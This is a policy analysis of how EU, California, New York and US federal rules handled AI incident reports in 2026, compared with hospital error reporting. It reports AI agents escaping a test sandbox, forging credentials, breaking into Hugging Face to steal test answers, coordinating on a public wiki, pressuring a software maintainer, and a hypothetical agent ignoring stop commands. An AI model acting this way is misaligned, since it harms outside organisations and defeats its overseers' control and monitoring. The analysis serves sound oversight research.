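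Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) applies. Küsters also reads Article 55 as covering only providers of models already on the market, and concludes that the Act offers no clear channel for reporting such an incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but that does not show it was required to.

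The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. Its preamble calls for a report when "the development or use" of a general-purpose model causes a serious incident, and development largely happens before release. Article 55 also requires providers to test their models for dangerous behaviour, which they can hardly put off until customers are using them. But a preamble helps courts interpret an article and cannot override it, and Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go wrong. It does make an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe a model's escape onto the internet well.

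The duty to report an incident with an unreleased model may depend on whether it counts as the same model as one already on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, as a single model. If an earlier version from that run is already on sale, the provider could find it hard to argue that a newer, unreleased version is not yet on the market. The provider would have a much stronger case for the exclusion if the model were entirely new. Two companies could therefore have identical escapes and only one would have to report, because they had trained their models differently.

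The Code suggests that signatories should report, because its commitment covers a model's whole life. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes. Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on July 8, before OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the break-in. It did not change Article 2(8) or the definition of a serious incident.

Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the exclusion covers the period when a dangerous ability is likely to first appear. Aviation handled a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. Küsters wants the Commission to decide how companies should report incidents from pre-release testing, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

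## How did the laws perform in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 AI models broke into the computers of several organisations, often while their developers were testing them. Only two of the four laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, were in force at the time. The best documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, whose models broke in, reported the incident to the European AI Office. California said the incident fell below its reporting threshold.

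### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that stop its public products from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of that environment and looked for the answers to the test on other companies' systems. Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

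- **Late May.** An OpenAI team sees an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **July 5.** The agents' activity has knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders of the response do not know how significant the message board is. Staff repair the service and testing resumes.
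- **July 11 and 12.** Over a weekend, agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **Week of July 13.** Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts the attacker out.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face publishes a notice. It has told law enforcement but does not know which model attacked it.
- **July 19.** A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity involving the company's own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests.
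- **July 20.** OpenAI connects that activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.
- **July 21.** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- **August 26.** OpenAI publishes a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, publish their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

Hugging Face, the victim, found the break-in first. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But its alert came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests.

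Hugging Face's notice was useful even without the developer's name. It said that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, that public models showed no sign of tampering, and that users should replace their access tokens as a precaution. But for five days nobody outside OpenAI could say whose model was responsible, and Hugging Face thought it might have been a freely downloadable one. A victim may therefore need the developer's help to explain where an attack came from.

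The reporting deadlines would not have made the news public any sooner. Counting from July 20, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on July 23, the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice on July 25, and California's 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI made its announcement before any of these dates.

### Did California require a report?

The break-in caused no deaths or injuries and only limited financial loss, so the only category it could fall under was the one for models that deceive their developer. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the elements of that category and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

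They found it debatable whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models got around restrictions and tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But the models may have been using every means available to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI reported in August that agents had forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems, which a lawyer could call deception. But forging a credential fools a computer, and the law may require something closer to misleading the developer's staff. OpenAI also found that its monitors could readily spot the misconduct in the agents' written reasoning, which suggests the agents were not hiding it there.

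The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". Circumventing controls would not be enough if the models did it by exploiting faulty software, without deceiving anyone.

The deception category is the only one that excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably falls outside this exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as they knew, OpenAI did not anticipate an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But KQED describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which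 leaves out the deception category. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

The hardest element to meet is the requirement that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and that this break-in fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the statute. On the other hand, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here models broke into a company's production systems with no human directing them. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were becoming capable enough that a real loss of control could happen.

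Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California said the break-in did not qualify under SB 53. By the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition that the three state laws share.

Arnold and Llerena consider this definition circular because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to greater danger, until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide. The Hugging Face case supports their view, since the forged credentials and the agents' reasoning became public on August 26, more than three weeks after a 15-day deadline would have passed.

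Even a compulsory report might have told California little, since the state's form requires only a short statement of what happened. Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that they thought policymakers needed answered, and OpenAI's August publication answered several of them:

- **Had the company seen similar behaviour before?** Yes, in late May.
- **How long did detection take?** About eight days from the first code execution on Hugging Face's servers.
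- **Did the company's monitoring catch it?** A security alert did, but the system that reads the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.
- **How different were these models from the public versions?** In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act required OpenAI to publish any of this. The company also chose what to include, although outsiders could partly check its account against the separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

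### What happened in Europe

Bastians and Herbosch confirm that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents in its guidance, but the guidance is not binding.

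The Act's exclusion for research and testing might also have applied, since OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. However, agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI would have had a weaker argument that the exclusion covered the whole event.

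The notification did give the AI Office information it could act on. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By mid-October it was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

By then the Commission had sent its first requests for information. They went out in late August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

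Officials can request information without waiting for a company to decide that an event counts as a serious incident, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information. But officials need some reason to ask, and the best-known incidents of 2026 were already public. The AI Office has since gained other ways to learn of problems. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 staff, and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers and reserved the right to interview company employees during investigations.

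### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents filled DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, with messages to one another. Anyone can edit the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Estimates of the agents' activity range from more than 15,000 edits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*) to about 18,000 messages (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*).

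Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4. The wiki's pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this because the agents had picked a site that keeps one. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders might never have found the messages.

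OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it publicly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident during that time, so they may have known about the wiki when OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26.

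Sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office about the wiki:

- **September 7.** The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing, which Hennis also treats as a fact.
- **September 18.** Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident.

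Both versions may come from the same exchange with the Commission. The Next Web quotes Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and the denial in Euractiv links to an earlier Euractiv article about that remark. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, and one outlet may have thought he meant a report about the wiki. OpenAI may also have sent the AI Office information that the Commission did not count as a formal report. Outsiders cannot check which version is right because the reports are confidential.

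OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report the incident. The Next Web noted that the agents stole nothing and that nobody had shown any measurable harm. Posting on a site that anyone can edit is hardly a serious cybersecurity breach. Constantin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. In California, someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their messages demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

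### RubyGems and OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 11, a week after the wiki story, independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

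A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. That reading may be correct. Even if the researchers are right, an attempted attack that caused no harm is a near miss, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover.

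On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI released it with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally.

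The framework appears to cover more than either law, because behaviour can be unexpected or concerning without harming anyone. An event like the wiki takeover seems to fit. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, and regulators cannot enforce it as a legal duty. It also came after outsiders had exposed two incidents that the company had not made public.

### Anthropic, the UK test and two late notices

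Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In October it published an account of unintended actions by its models, which it had itself reported to the government. Anthropic also told the Philadelphia police about the false tip.

Another Anthropic model misbehaved in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute described how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

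As described, neither the false tip nor the UK incident fits California's deception category, because the models deceived the police and a software maintainer rather than their developer.

In two other cases, companies were slow to tell outsiders. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google also delayed disclosing the Gemini attacks.

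Fischer and Presta add that developers mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents hack someone. The main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an AI system acts by itself, it is hard to identify the attacker. Fear of prosecution under that law is therefore unlikely to explain all of the delay, and companies may also worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputations.

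### How each incident came to light

The table compares eight of these cases. "Unclear" means that the published accounts cited here do not establish the point.

| Incident | Who detected it | Which authorities were told | When the public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Law enforcement and the AI Office | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Victim's notice, then developer's statement |
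| German wiki, May to June | Outside researchers; OpenAI's leaders also knew before publication | AI Office, but sources conflict | September 4 | Researchers' report |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | No formal report to the AI Office by September 18 | September 11 | Researchers' report |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | Australian government, a month after discovery | By late September | Unclear |
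| Three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models | Unclear | Unclear | End of July | Developer's statement |
| Unintended actions in Anthropic's October account | Anthropic | Government, by Anthropic itself | October | Developer's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test, July | Unclear | The institute is itself a government body | By October | Accounts from the institute and the developer |
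| Three companies hacked by Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later | Developer's reply to a newspaper |

No evidence shows that a report required by the EU AI Act or SB 53 brought any of the eight incidents to public attention. Researchers exposed two of them, a third came out because a newspaper asked questions, and the victim was the first to announce the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also disclosed some incidents themselves, but the published accounts don't show that either law made them do so.

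The table cannot show how often companies reported incidents to regulators under these laws, because it contains only incidents that became public. It would miss any that a company reported in confidence and nobody else discovered. The Hugging Face break-in is the only case in which sources agree that a developer notified an authority under one of these laws, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI, the developer, had to.

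## Who would learn of a reported incident today?

Most of the 2026 incidents were outside the reporting rules or borderline, so they are little help in showing where a report goes after a developer files it. A hypothetical case can show this better.

Calder is a fictional large frontier developer that sells its models in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In late February 2027, a car park operator in Lisbon is using one of Calder's agents to study its traffic records. The agent has permission only to read data, but it starts operating the barriers and ignores Calder's commands to stop. A barrier comes down on a cyclist and breaks her leg so badly that she needs surgery. Free software that should have blocked the agent's commands failed to do so. Two rival developers use the same software.

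On Monday, March 1, Calder's engineers work out what happened and shut the agent down. The company accepts that it lost control of the model and that the cyclist suffered serious harm in the EU law's sense. A real company might dispute either point, and Arnold and Llerena say "loss of control" is among the concepts in these laws that are hard to define. California and New York share a definition that doesn't depend on where the harm happens, so an accident in Portugal should count in both states.

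### From discovery to the first public trace

Suppose that Calder takes all the time the rules allow.

- **March 1.** Calder need not report to anyone yet. No US federal law clearly requires it to report at all, according to Fischer and Presta.
- **March 2.** If the agent were still running and might hurt someone else, Calder would have to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It has shut the agent down, so this duty doesn't apply.
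- **March 4.** New York's 72 hours end. The state's new office receives a few lines on what happened.
- **March 16.** California's 15 days end, and so does the Code's 15-day limit for serious harm to health. Cal OES gets roughly the same few lines as New York. The AI Office gets a fuller account, with the chain of events and Calder's response.
- **April 13.** Calder owes the AI Office an update, four weeks after its first report.
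- **June 29.** If Calder resolves the incident on April 30, it must send the AI Office a final report by this date, and must have explained the root cause.
- **January 1, 2028.** Cal OES and the New York office owe their yearly summaries.

By the summer, the AI Office would know that a particular piece of software had failed. Cal OES and the New York office might never find out, because Calder may amend its state reports but doesn't have to.

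Everyone else learns of the report only if someone decides to tell them. Cal OES may pass it to the governor, the Legislature or a federal agency after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York office has more freedom to share and could tell Cal OES, which would then hear of the accident up to 12 days before California's reporting deadline.

In Europe, Calder must also inform national authorities where appropriate, most obviously Portugal's. The AI Office may warn the other 26 member states. Governments outside the EU are not on California's list of recipients, and the Commission could give them confidential details only under a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to make such arrangements because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters to American cybersecurity.

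None of these reporting rules requires anyone to tell the cyclist. She knows a barrier hit her, but she may not know that an AI model moved it. The car park operator might tell her, or her lawyer might find out during a lawsuit. If she asked Cal OES for the report, it could refuse under the public records exemption. The two rival developers wouldn't hear about the incident either, and would keep using software that had already failed once.

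In California, the accident would probably first appear as an anonymised line in the summary due on January 1, 2028, 306 days after Calder discovered it. The line might record one loss-of-control incident with an injury, without naming the company, the model or the city. A Lisbon newspaper could have covered the accident months earlier without anyone connecting its story to the summary.

### If the barrier misses

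Now suppose the barrier lands a metre behind the cyclist. The model behaves the same way and the same software fails, but nobody gets hurt.

Calder then does not have to report the event to any of the three authorities. The event caused no harm and the agent hid nothing from Calder, so it meets neither the states' definition nor the EU's. As a signatory of the Code, Calder would still have to consider the near miss when it reviewed its safety framework, and the AI Office might learn of it much later through that review.

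| Who | If the barrier breaks her leg | If the barrier misses |
|---|---|---|
| New York office | Report by March 4 | No report |
| Cal OES | Report by March 16 | No report |
| AI Office | Report by March 16, then updates | No report, perhaps a later mention in other documents |
| Governors and legislatures | If an office forwards the report, otherwise a line in a yearly summary | Nothing |
| US federal agencies | If a state or Calder tells them | If Calder tells them |
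| Other EU states | If the AI Office or Calder tells them | If Calder tells them |
| Allied governments outside the EU | If the Commission or Calder tells them | If Calder tells them |
| Rival developers | If Calder or an authority warns them | If Calder warns them |
| The cyclist | If Calder, the operator or a court case reveals it | If Calder or the operator tells her |
| The public | An anonymised line in January 2028, unless someone discloses it sooner | Only if someone discloses it |

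### The federal channel

The US government has asked developers to report both kinds of event, but it has no law to compel them. In early October 2026, President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his administration's term for advanced AI. He had met the heads of the country's largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force can make demands of companies, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026) and so cannot fine those that refuse.

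Its first case came within days. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

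The task force responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put the defence undersecretary Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

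The task force also adopted a charter that day, giving it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on February 12, 2027, about two weeks before Calder's engineers make their discovery. Michael's system does not appear to have started by early December 2026. If the system isn't running by March, Calder could still contact federal officials but would have to choose which ones.

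A company would have reasons to cooperate even without a legal duty. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that didn't work with the government. Losing the right to sell abroad could cost a developer with many foreign customers far more than California's $1 million fine. The task force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor might find an incident that the company had not reported, depending on what records the auditor could see.

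To encourage reporting, the task force also urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. If agencies follow that advice, Calder would have less to fear from federal regulators, but the cyclist could still sue and a state attorney general could still investigate.

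It is not clear who could read a report sent through Michael's system. Officials running a system from the defence department might classify some reports, but the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act depend on what a document contains. A developer therefore could not be sure in advance that officials would keep its whole report confidential, whereas in California it largely could.

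Congress did give that assurance to the victims of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will require organisations such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information law. But the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule, which was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Under CIRCIA, officials would mostly learn of AI incidents from the victims, who may not know that a model was responsible.

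### What the voluntary federal guidance asks for

On October 16, the day after the task force met, the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to verifying containment before work resumes. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The reporting rules in California, New York and the EU require something like government notification, but not the other two.

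The guidance also covers many more events. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Calder's agent broke its limits in both versions of the story, so both would be control incidents, even though nobody was hurt in the second. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, so a jailbreak might fall under Michael's system but not this guidance.

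Companies could still read the guidance narrowly. In its press release, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance's definition doesn't include such impacts. A developer relying on the press release might decide that an escape confined to its own network didn't count. The agencies say that some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents, but they have left a common severity scale for future work, so for now each company has to decide which events are serious enough.

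Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies. If Calder used these channels, federal officials could hear about the Lisbon accident on March 1, before either state. The agencies "strongly encourage" companies to adopt the practices, in the NSA's words, but companies can ignore them without breaking the law.

Congress may eventually replace these requests with legal duties. By early December 2026, it had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A new regulator would be an obvious place to send incident reports, and unlike the task force, it would have legal authority to act on them.

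### Sharing among developers

The two rivals in the example have the most immediate use for Calder's findings. They could replace the faulty software within hours if they knew about it, but neither the states nor the EU requires Calder to warn them.

An industry channel might reach them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Such a channel suits technical warnings because engineers who run similar systems can use a detailed description immediately, and the companies don't have to publish a weakness before fixing it.

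It would help in the Lisbon case only if all three companies belonged to the Forum and Calder chose to tell the others. Calder might hesitate to describe its own failure to competitors, especially if it expected a lawsuit. Smaller companies that used the same software would not be told, and neither would the car park operator's other suppliers. Because members share information in confidence, outsiders cannot easily tell how often they warn one another or whether they did so during the 2026 incidents.

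Arnold and Llerena want government officials to have the power to warn vulnerable companies, and the public where appropriate, since many organisations may use the same flawed software. In the example, a two-line warning that named the software without naming Calder would be enough to protect the rivals. But Cal OES could not write one from the report it had received, because the report would not identify the software.

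### Can the offices that receive reports use them?

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it has handled AI incidents only since January 2026. On March 16 its staff would have to decide from a few sentences whether the Lisbon accident was urgent. Singer and colleagues include this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It will be difficult with the present form, because a broken leg in a car park looks like a minor accident unless the reader knows that the agent ignored commands to stop and that other companies depend on the same safeguard.

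Arnold and Llerena argue that if a report stays in "a state agency with limited authority", society bears the burden of reporting with little benefit. They think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats, and they expect the federal government to lead on these. They therefore want states to share reports with governors, legislatures and federal agencies, as long as the information remains confidential. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often don't know which details they need until after a serious event.

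This criticism applies more to Cal OES than to the other two authorities. The AI Office can demand further information and has been adding staff, and New York's office can write additional reporting requirements. Cal OES has neither power under SB 53. But sending a report to Washington would not solve the problem by itself, because federal officials would also need staff who could judge it, and the task force has no statutory power to make Calder fix anything.

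Some states also restrict access to developers' assessments of their most capable unreleased models more tightly than access to ordinary incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because they think sharing matters most for these assessments, which they consider a likely source of information about national security. California's legislators presumably worried that more readers would make leaks more likely, and a leaked account of an unreleased model could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Letting a few cleared federal specialists read the summaries would keep that risk fairly small.

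California has begun to address parts of this criticism. The governor's proposed shutdown power would give the state more authority. Cal OES is also gaining some expertise, as one person who co-wrote Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53 has since joined the agency. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the agency is recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.

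Cal OES's first formal account of how it has handled reports is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's register of required reports does not yet list one as filed. California officials have already commented on at least one event, saying that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify under SB 53. But the law does not require Cal OES to give even a count of reports during the year. If a developer reported an incident in January 2026, legislators might wait almost 12 months to learn of it.

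## Do people report more when reports stay confidential?

Nobody can yet test whether confidentiality makes AI companies report more, because the laws are new and the authorities have published no counts. Hospitals and airlines have used confidential reporting for decades. Their experience offers fairly good evidence that confidentiality leads individual staff to report more of their own mistakes and close calls, but much weaker evidence that it has the same effect on organisations that must report serious harm.

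### Two tracks for medical errors

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential study of medical mistakes, described two functions of a reporting system, holding hospitals and doctors accountable and helping them make care safer. It warned that it can be difficult for a single system to do both.

The Institute, which was part of the National Academies, therefore recommended two systems that would operate separately:

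- **Mandatory reports** would cover errors that kill or seriously harm a patient. Officials would analyse each one, follow up with the hospital and make the results of the analysis public.
- **Voluntary reports** would cover lesser events. They would have legal protection, so that a patient's lawyer could not obtain them for a lawsuit.

The public would see what officials had concluded about a death, and not necessarily the hospital's own first account of it.

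Congress created only the voluntary reporting system. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send protected reports to *patient safety organisations*, which study many reports together and advise hospitals on what to change. The system started slowly. The health department did not issue the final rule until November 2008, and American Medical News (2009) counted 20 certified organisations the following February.

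The states took on mandatory reporting. By October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report some harmful events, usually a short list of the worst ones. Some publish what they receive, and others keep it confidential.

The 2005 act's confidentiality protections make it hard to tell how much the act increased reporting. When federal investigators later counted how often hospitals told outsiders about harmful events, they had to leave out all reports sent to patient safety organisations.

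### What hospital executives expected

Hospital executives predicted that public reporting would backfire. For *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Weissman, Annas and colleagues surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers in six states. According to HealthDay, the survey reached 203 hospitals in 2002 and 2003. Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and could disclose some of the information, Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system.

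More than two-thirds of the hospital executives said mandatory, non-confidential systems discourage staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, according to the summary in *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. Three-quarters or more said such systems encourage lawsuits and have no effect on patient safety or harm it. Executives in states with confidential systems also said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in states with public systems.

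These answers are executives' predictions about publicity that their own hospitals would face. Executives who dislike bad press have a reason to predict that it will harm patients, and the survey did not compare their answers with the reports their hospitals filed.

Some of the other answers weaken the case for confidentiality. Over 90% of the executives said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. If those answers were accurate, publicity would mainly discourage reports of less serious events, which the Institute of Medicine already wanted to protect.

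Executives in states that already had mandatory systems were more supportive of non-confidential reporting than those in states without them, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. Their fears may have faded with experience, or these states may have been able to pass their laws because hospitals there already objected less.

### What hospitals miss when the public isn't watching

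Nurses normally file incident reports in their hospital's own system, which the public cannot read. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a January 2012 report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, estimated that these systems captured 14% of harmful events. This suggests that publicity is not the main obstacle to reporting.

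The HHS Office of Inspector General could count unreported events because it started from medical records. It took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses picked out records with signs of possible harm, and physicians reviewed those records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. The Office then asked each hospital whether its incident system contained a report of the event. It got answers about 293 events from 189 hospitals, which had reports of only 40 of those events.

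Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs.

Hospital administrators explained why each report was missing. For about 60% of all events, they thought staff had not recognised the event as something to report. The most common reasons were that nobody had made an obvious error, that the harm was a known side effect, or that the harm was slight or staff had put it right. Another 25% were events that staff usually report, and the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had reported all of those, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%.

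Training seems to have strongly affected what staff reported. They reported every patient fall in the sample, and hospital safety campaigns often target falls. But they reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, perhaps because catheters harm patients so often that staff had stopped seeing the harm as unusual.

The reasons don't include fear of punishment, but staff may still have been afraid. Administrators gave these reasons about two years after the events, and a manager may not know, or may not want to tell a federal investigator, that nurses fear being blamed. An internal system also keeps reports from the public but not from the nurse's employer. The true capture rate may have been somewhat above 14%, since some hospitals may have held back reports over liability concerns.

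The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, also from 2012, used the same sample to examine reporting to states. Investigators estimated that, of all the harmful events, 12% met a state's reporting rules and hospitals had reported 1%. In most of the unreported cases that met the rules, the hospital's own system had no record of the event, so the hospital probably did not know it had anything to report.

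### The 2025 follow-up

Investigators repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Physicians found 299 harmful events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had missed 49% of the 266. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely recorded.

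This is much higher than 14%, but the 2012 study counted only incident reports, whereas the later one also counted other ways of detecting harm. Hospitals had most often flagged the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Neither method relies on anyone volunteering a report, so staff may not have become any more willing to file one.

The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 18%, the hospital did not routinely record such events.
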